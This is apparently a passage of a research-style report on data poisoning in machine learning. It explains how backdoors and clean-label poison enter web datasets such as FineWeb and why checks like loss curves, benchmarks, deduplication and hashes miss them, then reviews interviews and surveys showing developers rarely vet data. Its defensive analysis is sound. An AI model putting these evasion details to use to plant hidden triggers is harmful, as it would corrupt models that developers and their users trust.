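# Why training data is rarely checked for tampering, and why subtle poisoning goes unnoticed

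## What data poisoning is and what routine checks look at

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training data to change how the trained model behaves. Models learn from examples. A spam filter learns from messages that people have marked as spam or wanted mail, and a language model learns from very large amounts of text. Anyone who can slip examples into the training set can influence what the model learns without touching the model itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers targeted software that generates signatures for detecting computer worms. The wider field of adversarial machine learning now studies poisoning alongside other attacks on machine-learning systems and the defences against them.

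*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) points out that not every organisation has the time and money to gather and label data in a controlled setting. Developers therefore often train on data that other people collected. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) notes that people who build datasets often invite strangers to contribute, whereas security staff use firewalls and passwords to keep strangers out of computer systems.

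### From a web page to a released model

FineWeb, a collection of English web text that the company Hugging Face published in 2024, is a good dataset to follow because its makers described every step of building it. It holds 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers often treat such details as trade secrets, so the steps behind most commercial models' training data are harder to trace.

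The chain begins with whoever writes a web page. Common Crawl, a foundation whose crawler has copied websites since 2007, collects the pages, and FineWeb draws on 96 of its snapshots from 2013 to 2024. This stage is the most open to tampering because an outsider needs no access to anybody's systems. Goldblum and colleagues describe an attacker who places altered material on the web and waits for a crawler to collect it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and other agencies in four countries, adds that Wikipedia publishes copies of itself at known times. Somebody who edits a page just before the copy is made can get the edit into the dataset even if volunteers soon reverse it.

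Hugging Face staff then extracted the main text of each page, dropped addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, kept pages that a language classifier scored at 0.65 or more for English, and applied a first set of quality filters. That left about 36 trillion tokens. Removing duplicates within each snapshot reduced the total to 20 trillion, and further filters reduced it to 15 trillion. Tampering at this stage would require an insider or an intruder with access to the archive, the code or the filter lists.

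Hugging Face then put the dataset on its own public hosting service and announced regular updates, so a developer who finds a changed file has no particular reason for alarm. Each record includes the page's address, the date of the crawl and the archive file it came from, but these details don't identify who wrote the page or why.

Other developers download the result and build on it. *GneissWeb* (2025) builds another dataset from FineWeb, citing its size and the performance of models trained on it. *FineWeb2* (2025) reuses the first steps of the FineWeb process for text in other languages. Hugging Face also filtered FineWeb to an educational subset, which it used in trial runs to decide the design of SmolLM3, a language model described in Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). By this stage, the people who train a model may be several steps removed from anyone who has looked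 at the pages.

After downloading the data, the developer is responsible for protecting the copy against insiders and intruders. The developer mixes it with other data, cleans it again, and either trains the model or pays an outside firm to train it, which gives that firm a chance to tamper too. Finally, the developer evaluates the model on test data. According to Cinà and colleagues, a developer who gets satisfactory results assumes that the model will do as well elsewhere, and deploys it. Companies that build on the released model inherit whatever it learned.

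### Kinds of poisoning

Cinà and colleagues use the example of a model that sorts photographs into dogs and parrots. In availability poisoning, an attacker aims to lower the model's overall performance, for instance by swapping the labels on many training photographs so that it becomes worse at telling dogs from parrots in general. In targeted poisoning, the attacker changes the model's behaviour only on chosen inputs or topics, for instance by making it label one particular dog a parrot while it sorts everything else correctly. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a yellow sticker, to a small share of the training pictures and labels those pictures "parrot". The finished model handles ordinary pictures well but calls anything with the sticker a parrot. A backdoor is thus targeted poisoning that takes effect only when the trigger is present, although NIST lists the two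 under separate headings.

The same article gives an example with text. A company that wants a competitor's promotional emails to disappear sends out a flood of spam containing the competitor's name. The spam filter learns to associate the name with spam and moves the competitor's genuine offers to the junk folder. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish attacks that require changing only the training data from backdoors, in which the attacker must also get a trigger into a later input. This example is close to a backdoor because the name works much like a trigger, but the competitor supplies it in every message.

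The spam example also illustrates clean-label poison, meaning a poisoned example whose label or answer looks correct to a person reading it. The messages in the flood really are spam, so a person checking each one would agree with every label. Photographs take the attacker more work. He adds faint noise to a picture of a parrot so that the model's internal representation of it resembles that of one chosen dog, but a person still sees a parrot labeled "parrot".

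These types differ in how easily a developer will notice them. According to NIST, developers can usually detect availability poisoning by monitoring standard performance measures, because the damage is large. Exceptions include poison that raises a model's energy consumption without changing its accuracy. NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". As a rule of thumb, the NSA and its partners tell operators that a gradual change in a model's performance during use suggests that real-world data no longer matches the training data, while an abrupt change suggests an attacker. This rule is more useful for availability poisoning than for targeted poisoning, which may not change overall performance at all.

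### What developers ordinarily check

To see whether a training run is working, the team watches the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the training data. Hugging Face advises looking for a curve that falls smoothly, without wild spikes, but warns in its playbook against relying on loss alone, even for this purpose. Training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on web pages because the next token is easier to predict, but it does not necessarily give a more capable model. Loss is also an average, so it can hide a change in one ability.

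Held-out accuracy measures whether a model has learned something general or only memorised its examples. Developers keep part of the data out of training and test the model on it afterwards. This part often comes from the same collection as the training data, so a good score shows that the model can handle similar data. The inputs an attacker cares about are usually too rare in the held-out data to change the score noticeably.

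Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare models' abilities. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, GSM8K has about 1,300 school mathematics problems, and HumanEval has 164 small programming tasks. Penedo and colleagues wanted benchmarks on which models scored almost alike after training on different random samples of the same dataset, so that any difference in score would reflect the dataset as a whole rather than the particular sample. This is sensible for comparing filters, but if swapping one random sample for another hardly changes a score, the score can reveal little about any small group of pages.

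Format tests check whether files load and records are complete, so a poisoned record with every field in place passes them. The NSA guidance recommends one such test, which is to check before training starts that metadata, the descriptive information attached to data, is complete and consistent.

Developers remove duplicates so that models memorise less and the data is more varied, as *DataComp-LM* (2024) explains. The NSA guidance of 2025 also links duplicates to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. For FineWeb, the software compared pages by their five-word sequences. It computed 112 short codes for each page, divided them into 14 groups of eight, and treated two pages as duplicates if all eight codes in any group matched. If *s* is the similarity of the two pages, the probability of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is 98.8% for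 pages that are 85% similar, 77% at 75%, and about 5% at 50%. This procedure reduces the number of near-identical poisoned pages, but it keeps pages that make the same false claim in different words. It also keeps copies from different dates, because the team compared pages only within each snapshot after finding that comparing them across all 96 did little to improve benchmark scores. A page that stays online for years can therefore enter the dataset many times.

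Quality filters are meant to remove text that would make the model worse. Penedo and colleagues began with more than 50 statistics about pages, derived 16 candidate filters from them, and kept the three that improved benchmark scores most. One removes pages where 12% or fewer of the lines end in a punctuation mark. Another removes pages where repeated lines make up at least 10% of the characters, and the third removes pages made up mostly of very short lines. These filters catch menus and lists of keywords, but not a clear, well-punctuated page that contains a deliberate falsehood.

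Finally, people look at samples. The FineWeb team did this to judge quality. They checked how much menu clutter remained in extracted text, and they looked at pages from a 2013 snapshot, where they found advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and bad formatting. Someone reading for quality might well notice a crude attack, but a small sample will seldom include a rare poisoned page, and clean-label poison looks right even to someone who inspects it.

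So a developer can run all seven checks competently without ever asking whether somebody meant harm, though the checks will remove some poison by accident. FineWeb's datasheet warns users about toxic pages, social bias and a shortage of computer code, but does not mention tampering. Somebody at Hugging Face may have looked for it, but a developer who downloads the dataset cannot tell from the datasheet.

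### Quality control, file integrity and vetting

Vetting means examining data for deliberate tampering, while quality control looks for anything that would make the model worse, whatever the cause. The two can share tools, since a program that flags unusual records may turn up a broken page or a poisoned one. But someone doing quality control discards the flagged record and moves on, whereas someone vetting the data also wants to know who put it there and what else came from the same source.

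The NSA guidance uses "data quality control" more broadly, to include detecting poisoned samples, so a company that reports quality control in an industry survey may or may not be checking its data for poisoning.

A separate check, for file integrity, uses cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The agencies recommend that curators publish a hash for each item when they list it, and that developers compute the hash again at download and discard any item that doesn't match. This protects against items being replaced after they are listed. For example, if a dataset consists of links to images and the owner of one of the sites lets the domain lapse, a new owner can put a different picture at the old address. The hash check will detect the change because the new picture's hash won't match the published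 one.

A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since somebody computed the hash, so it can't reveal poison that was already there. The guidance therefore says curators should also verify that changed data is free of malicious material and, as far as they can, certify the same for the whole dataset at publication. Hashes are even less useful for data from web crawls, because no trusted original exists to compute them from. A hash of FineWeb's files, for example, can only be computed after the crawl, when any poisoned page is already in the data. The agencies call finding malicious content in data on this scale "a best-effort endeavor" and say that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods.

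### Two claims and the evidence for them

The worry about poisoning in shared data rests on two claims. The first is that most developers who train on other people's data do not examine it for tampering. The second is that subtle poisoning, meaning targeted poisoning with or without a trigger, passes routine checks. Either could be true without the other. If routine checks caught subtle poisoning, it would matter little that few developers examine their data. If both claims hold, they reinforce each other, because a developer who sees normal scores has no prompt to examine the data.

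Establishing whether vetting is rare requires evidence of what developers do. Interviews can show how developers think about shared data and why they leave it unchecked, but they reach few people, who are seldom chosen at random. Surveys reach more people, but depend on what respondents remember, what they admit and how they interpret the questions. Measurements of shared datasets give more direct evidence of behaviour, since a researcher can see whether a curator published hashes and sometimes whether downloaders check them, but they don't detect vetting that a company does in private. Costs and legal duties help explain why a developer would or would not vet data, but don't show how many do.

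Researchers can test directly whether subtle poisoning goes unnoticed. They can poison data, train a model on it and compare its scores with those of a clean model, or run filters and scanners over data in which they know where the poison is. These experiments show what can happen under the test conditions, but not how often anyone attempts poisoning outside a laboratory. Researchers can also prove limits on what any detector could achieve, given stated assumptions about the attacker.

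Known incidents bear on both claims and are the hardest evidence to interpret. They show how real tampering was discovered and whether a routine check helped. But unnoticed poisoning is never recorded, so a short list of incidents is about equally consistent with poisoning being rare and with few people looking for it.

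## What interviews say about why data goes unvetted

Three research groups asked people who build machine-learning systems how they protect those systems from attack, and published the answers in 2020, 2022 and 2023. Few interviewees had deliberately defended a model. Other interviews, published between 2021 and 2026, were about data quality rather than attacks, but describe many of the same working conditions.

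### Twenty-one interviews with data scientists and engineers

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) give the fullest account in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. They interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers for an average of 80 minutes each, recruiting them through Upwork, a freelancing website, and offering $89 per interview. The participants had between one and 14 years' experience and lived on five continents. One forecast sales, another worked on transcripts of conference calls, and a third analysed data for a military intelligence agency.

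The interviewers tried not to prompt participants to think about security. The job offer didn't mention it, and the first questions were about education, colleagues and current projects. They asked about adversarial machine learning (AML) only in the last part. They first had participants explain what they understood by the term, and some confused it with generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing artificial images and other data. The interviewers then gave a definition so that the remaining answers would be about the same thing.

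Nearly half the participants did not know about adversarial machine learning, and 20 of the 21 had not implemented any defence against it. Only one had tested a model for vulnerability to such attacks before release, and nobody monitored a model for them afterwards.

They did test their models in other ways, typically by measuring precision, recall, F1 score or AUC. Precision is the share of flagged items that the model was right to flag, and recall is the share of items it should have flagged that it did flag. The F1 score combines the two as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. All of these summarise performance over a whole test set. Suppose a spam filter receives 1,000 spam messages, catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 100 wanted messages. Its F1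 score is 90%. If poisoning makes it miss five more, all from a sender the attacker wants to help, the score falls to 89.7%, which a developer could easily put down to chance. If the test set contains no messages from that sender, the score doesn't change.

Some participants also tried to break their models by hand. One invited colleagues to enter anything they liked, and others tried negative numbers, very large numbers or complicated sentences. These tests are meant to find accidental errors, and they would expose a backdoor only if somebody happened to enter the trigger. Some participants tracked a model's accuracy once it was in use or relied on clients to report errors, and one occasionally compared current data with data from a month earlier. Mink and colleagues think such monitoring might reveal poisoning that badly damages performance, but only after the damage has occurred.

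### Security as a separate subject

The participants' explanations began with how they saw their profession. One said, "I consider computer science and cybersecurity completely separate fields." Those who did worry about data mostly worried about leaks. A participant who worked on financial forecasts and faulty car parts said that "the data should not get leaked" and could not think of any danger specific to models. Somebody who thinks of data security as preventing leaks has no reason to examine incoming data.

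Their training did little to change this view. Their employers' security courses covered topics like passwords and phishing, which one participant called "very, very basic stuff". Three participants had come across AML in university courses, but none of them could describe a concrete defence. Many had learned much of their trade from online courses, but nobody had come across AML in one.

Participants learned what clients demanded, so clients could have led them to learn about adversarial machine learning (AML). One participant had taken certificates "to convince the big clients that you are really data privacy oriented". But participants thought clients were unlikely to know about AML, and Mink and colleagues knew of no AML certificate that a client could have asked for. The exception was the participant in military intelligence, who said of attacks, "we see it all the time." Even there,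 clients seldom demanded protection. The team set its own requirements and had to persuade the sales staff and engineers of private data suppliers that the threat was real.

People who had heard of poisoning could still misunderstand how it works. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees, asking them to draw their systems and mark where an attacker might strike. One said that a poisoner "would have to get through the Google cloud infrastructure". Another thought that a backdoor could get into the company's models only through malicious software libraries. Yet of the 14 interviewees who completed a questionnaire, nine had doctorates and 12 had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning.

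An outsider can poison a web dataset without breaking into any system, but both interviewees were imagining a break-in. A developer who thinks of poisoning this way will rely on passwords and access controls and see no need to check data collected in the usual way.

### Data that passes from one team to another

In many companies, one team collects data and another trains the model. "We also don't know what other teams are doing," one interviewee told Mink and colleagues. A data scientist was unsure whether the data engineers took any security precautions, and a data engineer knew little about what the modelling team would do with the data.

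This separation matters more for backdoors than for most software faults. An attacker plants a backdoor during data collection, and the developer has to catch it then or during training, but its effect appears only when the model is in use. If a different team runs each stage, the people who notice the strange behaviour may never have seen the data, and the team that handled the data may never hear about the problem.

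Participants dealt with this ignorance by trusting whoever supplied the data. One, who built software to summarise clients' contracts, said, "We just get it from [the client] and then we train." Several regarded their data as internal and therefore safe, although they did not know whether anyone had protected it. But data from a familiar client may still have come from strangers, for example if the client bought it or collected it from a website.

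Hardly any participants were responsible for checking whether data had been tampered with. One reported a dedicated team for adversarial machine learning (AML), but another, who summarised contracts, said, "There's no person as such, responsible for the security." Others thought that protecting models was a matter for web developers, IT staff or the owner of the company. One participant answered, "It's not my problem, actually." Some took precautions on their own initiative, such as removing private information from a dataset. Others said they just followed company rules, so they won't vet data unless a rule requires it.

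Four of Bieringer and colleagues' 15 participants also placed responsibility for such attacks elsewhere, for instance with other teams or with the client. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) found organisations passing responsibility to their suppliers. These researchers, who worked at Microsoft, interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person in charge of security at each of 28 organisations. Ten of the organisations bought machine learning as a service, and one respondent said the provider was expected to supply robust algorithms. Many security analysts also believed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were inherently safe from manipulation. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that the analysts were used to ordinary software and assumed that Google or Facebook would have tested the toolkits thoroughly. But even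 a flawless toolkit will train a model on poisoned data if the developer supplies it.

### Time, money and prestige

"There is no time nor energy to develop security defenses," said a participant whose employers allowed little time for projects. The participant in military intelligence thought adequate protection would require three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. Others objected that some defences make models less accurate, and one said a bank would not accept this because it would lose money.

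These objections were to AML defences in general, and not all of them apply equally to vetting. Examining data takes time and skill, so the complaints about deadlines and salaries still apply. The complaint about accuracy is weaker, because examining a dataset doesn't change the model. Accuracy suffers only if the developer then mistakenly discards a lot of good data.

Participants also didn't know what tools they could use. When asked how they would begin, one said, "I will look for Python packages," and another would have started with whatever Google Cloud offered. Mink and colleagues point out that several toolkits for adversarial machine learning already existed, but none of the 21 participants knew of any. The main source of detailed information was research papers, which participants found hard to follow and harder to apply. In the interviews by Siva Kumar and colleagues, 22 of the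 25 organisations that gave a satisfactory answer said they lacked the right tools and wanted guidance. That paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, but its detailed results support 22 of 25.

When time is short, data work suffers particularly badly because it has low status. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews with 53 practitioners in India, the United States and East and West Africa, conducted between May and July 2020. They worked on systems where mistakes can endanger people, such as cancer or landslide detection. According to the paper, AI developers know that data quality matters and often spend a great deal of time on it, but the field treats this work as routine and gives the credit to people who build new models.

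They found that 92% of their participants had experienced at least one "data cascade", meaning a problem with data that leads to further problems later, and 45% had experienced two or more in a single project. For example, models trained on very clean images to detect eye disease failed in clinics because of small specks of dust on the pictures. The teams had few warning signs and tended to discover such problems late.

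Nobody was trying to hide these accidental faults, so developers would probably do worse against an attacker who chooses poisoned examples to escape notice. The eye-disease models also failed on ordinary patients, so somebody eventually found out, but ordinary users of a backdoored model may never see a failure that could be traced back to the data.

### Doubts about whether anyone would attack

Seven of the 15 people interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability. One who worked in medicine asked "what could you, achieve from that, by fooling our model". This doubt may be justified in some cases, since not every model makes decisions that an outsider would profit from changing. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that the lack of concern might mean harmful attacks were still rare. But one participant who worked in cybersecurity had seen plenty of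 criminals exploit gaps in AI systems to commit fraud, probably without knowing that researchers had a name for what they were doing.

Another participant, whose company let people upload images, said it had not seen many attempts at abuse: "So it's not really a concern, poisoning." This is reassuring only if poisoning would have been obvious or somebody had been looking for it, because a company with subtly poisoned, unexamined data would have had the same experience.

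Siva Kumar and colleagues asked 28 organisations which attack on a list would harm them most. Ten chose poisoning, more than any other attack, and four chose backdoors, which were listed separately. (The published votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.) The researchers think poisoning may have come to mind because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that members of the public taught to post abuse in 2016. Yet only five of the organisations had a working knowledge of AML, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. Doubt about attackers may also explain this lack of preparation. One security analyst, who was busy with malware and fraudulent emails, said that AML "looks futuristic".

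So ignorance can't be the whole explanation. An organisation may agree that poisoning would be the most damaging attack and still do nothing about it because other attacks happen every week. If so, telling developers about poisoning will not be enough to make them vet data. Somebody would also have to persuade them that an attack is likely, or make vetting a condition of doing business.

### Precautions taken for other reasons

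The three studies of attacks seem to differ on how common defences are. Mink and colleagues found that one of their 21 participants had a defence, and Siva Kumar and colleagues found that three of their 25 organisations secured their machine-learning systems. But in the interviews by Bieringer and colleagues, eight of 15 participants mentioned something that would make an attack on a model harder.

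Most of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Bieringer and colleagues included any technique that would hinder an attacker, whatever the reason for using it. Three participants had people review part of the process, but not as a defence. Others retrained their models on difficult examples to improve performance. Only a few saw the connection with attacks. One of them said the company would have to check user feedback by hand and did not "blindly trust" it.

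So some developers who have never heard of poisoning still have some protection against it. That protection is fragile, because a company that employs reviewers to find labelling mistakes may stop the reviews to save money once mistakes become rare, without realising that they were also its only defence against tampering.

### Newer interviews

Most of the participants in the three studies of attacks built models for particular business tasks, and they spoke before or shortly after large language models became widely used. Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024), in *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, interviewed ten people at Google who worked on data for large language models. They considered data quality a top priority but agreed little on what it meant or how to measure it. They evaluated data by intuition or with programs they wrote themselves. Without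 a common standard, a developer who hears that another team has checked a dataset can't tell what the team looked for.

Mbodji, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 software engineering researchers and three AI engineers about problems with datasets of computer code for *SIEVE*, which comes closer to the case of shared public data. Participants rarely reported the faults they found. Teams often spent time on a dataset, gave up on it because of its quality, and moved on without telling anybody, even other teams in the same research group. Many people could no longer remember the names of the datasets they had dropped. Participants usually learned about legal problems, such as unclear licences, from colleagues, talks or reviewers rather than by checking.

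If people respond the same way to signs of poisoning, a user who notices odd examples will quietly switch to another dataset. That protects the user's own model, but the original dataset stays online and the next user downloads it without any warning. The interviews also suggest that an absence of complaints about a popular dataset is weak evidence that its users found nothing wrong, because people who did find problems often kept them to themselves. However, Mbodji and colleagues summarize the interviews only briefly and use them to argue for their own certification scheme.

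*Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports the most recent interviews, held between April and June 2026 with 16 practitioners at nine organisations, more than half of them in the car industry or other safety-critical work. It describes the same division of responsibility that Mink and colleagues found three years earlier. Individual teams looked after their own sources, models or checks, but no one was in charge of the whole chain. A fault could therefore pass through several stages that each looked correct.

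The interviews also show how developers cope when there is too much data to read. One engineer worked with laser scans of roads, in which people had marked features such as lane lines. An automatic check could not tell whether a line was in the wrong place, and there was "no way to check every one of them" by hand. So the team trained a first model on the marked scans and ran it over all the data. They took unusually high loss as a sign that the marking was wrong, and corrected it before training again.

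This works well for isolated mistakes, which stand out because the model has learned from many correct examples. But as Gopinath and colleagues point out, the model has learned from the same kind of markings it is judging, so it shares their blind spots. They are concerned with accidental errors, but a consistent set of poisoned examples would presumably go undetected for the same reason. If the first model has learned the attacker's pattern, the poisoned examples will agree with its predictions and their loss will be low.

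Another participant, who worked on training data for a language model, described a strict copyright check on incoming data and said, "we only include in our LLM data that has checked all these boxes." Data could pass if it had a permissive licence or was covered by an explicit contract. This fits what the freelancers said about clients and certificates, which was that developers check data for what someone requires them to check. But the same participant complained that at this scale it was impossible to know which data was legal, and a rule that data must be free of tampering could run into the same difficulty.

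Deliberate tampering with training data is not among the six themes that Gopinath and colleagues drew from their interviews, but they asked about quality, so this doesn't show that participants ignored the danger. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that at an industry meeting on software supply chains in September 2024, one participant said that checking whether anybody had tampered with a downloaded model was still an open problem. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports that a year later, participants discussed a new idea, which was to record the sources of training data and keep hashes of it. People who attend such meetings probably know more about security than most developers do, so if the idea was new to their discussions in 2025, it was probably not yet routine elsewhere.

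Recent papers that describe practitioners as unaware may rest on older evidence. For example, *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) relies on earlier studies, including one from 2021, for its statement that awareness is generally low.

### From client data to public datasets

The people interviewed by Mink and colleagues worked mostly with data from clients or their own companies, such as financial records, customer data, recorded calls, and answers to company surveys. The list of participants mentions web scraping for only two of them and names no downloaded public dataset. When they said they trusted their data, they were talking about data from people they knew. The idea that developers also trust public datasets is an inference from these interviews.

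Most of the obstacles to vetting data have nothing to do with where the data came from. A developer who has never studied security, has no time for it and knows of no tools will have the same problems with a public dataset as with any other. The people who collect public data are also further removed from the people who use it, and the two groups may never talk to each other. Security analysts who trust a toolkit because Google published it might well trust a dataset for the same reason.

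On the other hand, a developer may have a contract and years of experience with a client, and may be more suspicious of a stranger's files from the internet. The largest developers of language models also have security departments and far more money than a typical client on Upwork. Interviewers have found it difficult to learn what such companies do. Bieringer and colleagues approached two large multinationals, and both refused to take part after assessing the risks. Siva Kumar and colleagues reached 18 organisations with more than 1,000 employees, but their results date from 2020.

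All the samples are small, and none is random. Mink and colleagues looked for a varied group and stopped when new interviews produced no new themes, which is a good way to find out what obstacles exist but not how common they are. None of their 21 participants monitored for attacks, but even in a random sample, that result would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with as many as 13% of all practitioners doing so (0.87²¹ is about 5%). The sample of Siva Kumar and colleagues leans towards organisations with more reason than most to think about attacks, since 22 of the 28 were in fields such as finance, health care, government and cybersecurity, yet defences were rare even in those fields.

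The researchers also had to rely on what participants told them. People usually like to appear careful, so participants who admitted to having no defences were probably telling the truth about their own work. Their accounts of their colleagues' work are less reliable. A freelancer who trains a model on a client's data, for example, may never learn that the client's security staff examined it first. Because the teams were so isolated, some participants who said nobody checked the data may only have meant that they had never heard of anyone doing so.

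## What surveys say about awareness, exposure and defences

The interviews explain why developers leave data unexamined, but they included too few people to show how common this is. Researchers have also run questionnaires with 12 to 271 respondents each. The questions covered whether respondents had heard of poisoning, how likely they thought an attack was, where their training data came from, and what they did to prevent failures.

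### Awareness of poisoning

Between July and October 2020, *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people who work with machine learning, using an online questionnaire advertised on LinkedIn, Reddit and the researchers' institutional channels. Of the 1,471 people who opened it, 94 finished, and 83 remained after the researchers removed students. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the study as interviews with 72 participants.

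The questionnaire listed four attacks, including poisoning, and briefly explained each so that people who knew an attack by another name could still recognise it. Even so, 24% of respondents had heard of none of them. The share who had never heard of poisoning was at least that high, because some of the others may have known only a different attack. It was probably higher still among practitioners in general. People who already cared about security and privacy had more reason to take part, because the invitation mentioned those topics and respondents were not paid. These answers are six years old, though, and more people may have heard of poisoning since.

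About 65% of respondents called securing their models important or very important. Boenisch and colleagues also scored each person's awareness by the attacks and defences they knew, and found almost no relation between this score and the importance ratings (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match). Years of experience with machine learning had the strongest link to awareness, with a correlation of 0.36, while a higher degree made no detectable difference. A developer who calls security important may therefore know very little about it, so high ratings in other surveys should not be taken as evidence of awareness.

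Kakkad and colleagues asked which backgrounds make people worry about such attacks. They recruited only 12 respondents, some at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and the rest through a message board for alumni of the researchers' university. Concern was associated with education (*p* = 0.017) and work experience (*p* = 0.035) in security, but not in machine learning (*p* = 0.101 and 0.056). Here *p* is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none. The difference between 0.035 and 0.056 is too small to mean much. The researchers made six such comparisons, and a standard correction for that would lower the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, which neither security result meets.

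A larger survey gives the idea better support. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. The 40 who said they knew about adversarial machine learning were more concerned about every real attack on the list than the other 99. Respondents who knew more about machine learning in general were more concerned about two other attacks, but not about poisoning. People at IT security companies also rated backdoors as more relevant than other respondents did. Somebody can therefore be very good at building models without worrying about the data, like the freelancers Mink and colleagues interviewed. The survey can't show whether knowing about attacks leads to concern, though, because people who already worry about attacks may read about them.

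### Expected and reported attacks

Of the 139 respondents, only 17.2% rated the likelihood of an attack on their AI systems within the next 12 months as high or very high, while 49.6% rated it as low or very low.

Twenty-four respondents (17.3%) said that somebody had already got around their AI systems. But when Grosse and colleagues asked what had happened, only five described an attack on machine learning, and two of those described poisoning. Others described data breaches or intruders who used the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and several wrote too little to interpret. One of the poisoning reports was vague. In the other, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data either stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would threaten their jobs. Passwords and firewalls would not have stopped them, because they had legitimate access to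 the data.

The two reports of poisoning from 139 people (1.4%) include only cases that somebody noticed, and people are least likely to notice subtle poisoning. Respondents could also mistake accidents for attacks. One described an apparent poisoning in which a single malware family dominated the training data and made the new model worse than the old one, but the cause turned out to be a badly configured filter. The team had a reason to investigate because performance had dropped.

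The researchers also gave each respondent a two-sentence description of poisoning, without naming it, and asked how relevant it was and why. Among those who explained why it was not very relevant, the most common reason, given 14 times, was that outsiders could not get at the data. Nine said the attack did not apply to their kind of work, and eight doubted anybody would attempt it. Only five pointed to people who reviewed the data or the process, and another five to some other defence. One of them wrote that "the training data is curated by us". Curating may include a search for tampering, but it may also mean only choosing useful examples and correcting labels.

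Surveys may also overstate concern. As a check on the answers, Grosse and colleagues included a made-up attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it as clearly less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern, so a few people will apparently report concern about any attack that a survey lists.

Surveyed organisations had more security precautions in place if someone had already got around their systems, if they had been using machine learning for longer, or if the respondent thought an attack was likely. These precautions included documentation, fail-safe plans and procedures for responding to incidents, none of which requires examining training data. If the same pattern holds for vetting data, organisations that have never noticed poisoning will be the least likely to look for it.

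### Private datasets built from public data

People who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders could not reach the data. The same researchers later tested this belief in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. The survey excluded people who only used products such as ChatGPT, and about half of the participants had models in production.

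Of these respondents, 71.6% said that outsiders could not access their training data, and only 6.6% said that it was publicly accessible. Among respondents whose data was inaccessible, 47.1% used no data from public sources such as the internet, but 7.4% had taken between half and three quarters of their data from such sources, and 10% had taken more than three quarters. Restricting access to a web dataset does not remove poison that somebody added to a page before the crawler collected it.

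The size of this group is uncertain. If it were 71.6% of 271, or 194 people, the 47.1% who said they used no public data would number 91, but only about 82 people in the whole sample said so. The published percentages match whole numbers of people if the group had 121 members. Respondents could describe their data either as under access control or as "not accessible at all", so the breakdown may cover only those who chose the second answer. In that case, the 10% who relied mostly on public data were 12 people. Otherwise, they were about 19.

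A company that collects all its own data may still depend on other people's data if it fine-tunes a model from elsewhere. In the same survey, 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. Anyone who fine-tunes a model inherits what it learned in pre-training, often without being able to examine the pre-training data. Grosse and colleagues point out that an attacker who tampers with a model doesn't need to touch the data of those who reuse it.

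Respondents with more experience of machine learning used somewhat less public data, as did those on more mature projects, although both correlations were weak (−0.23 and −0.24). Experience of AI security had no statistically significant link to public data use. This suggests that developers who avoid public data mostly have reasons other than fear of poisoning, such as wanting examples that fit their own task. Teaching developers about attacks might therefore not change where they get their data.

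### How much data an attacker can alter

Grosse and colleagues used their results to argue that research on poisoning needs more experiments in which the attacker can change less than 10% of the training data. In an earlier review of published experiments by Cinà and colleagues, 13 of 16 papers on poisoning had the attacker alter between 10% and 30% of the data, and the other three had the attacker alter even more. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 assumed 10% to 30% and 12 assumed less than 10%. But Grosse and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10.7% of their respondents drew between 10% and 30% of their training data from public sources. Another 20.4% drew less than 10%, and 30.3% drew none.

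Part of the gap in the middle may come from the questionnaire, whose answer options jump from "10%–15%" to "25%–50%". A respondent who took 20% of their data from public sources had no correct option. The researchers also had to estimate some figures because their answer categories didn't match the ranges in the review.

More importantly, the share of public data in a training set is only an upper limit on what an outsider could alter. A company that trains entirely on web pages does not face an attacker who controls 30% of the web. Realistic attackers may control only a tiny fraction of its dataset, so the criticism applies even to developers who use a great deal of public data. Those developers are still at risk, because experiments have since shown that very small shares of poisoned data can be enough. An experiment that poisons a tenth of the data therefore gives a misleading idea of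 what a developer would have to find.

### What developers who reuse models examine

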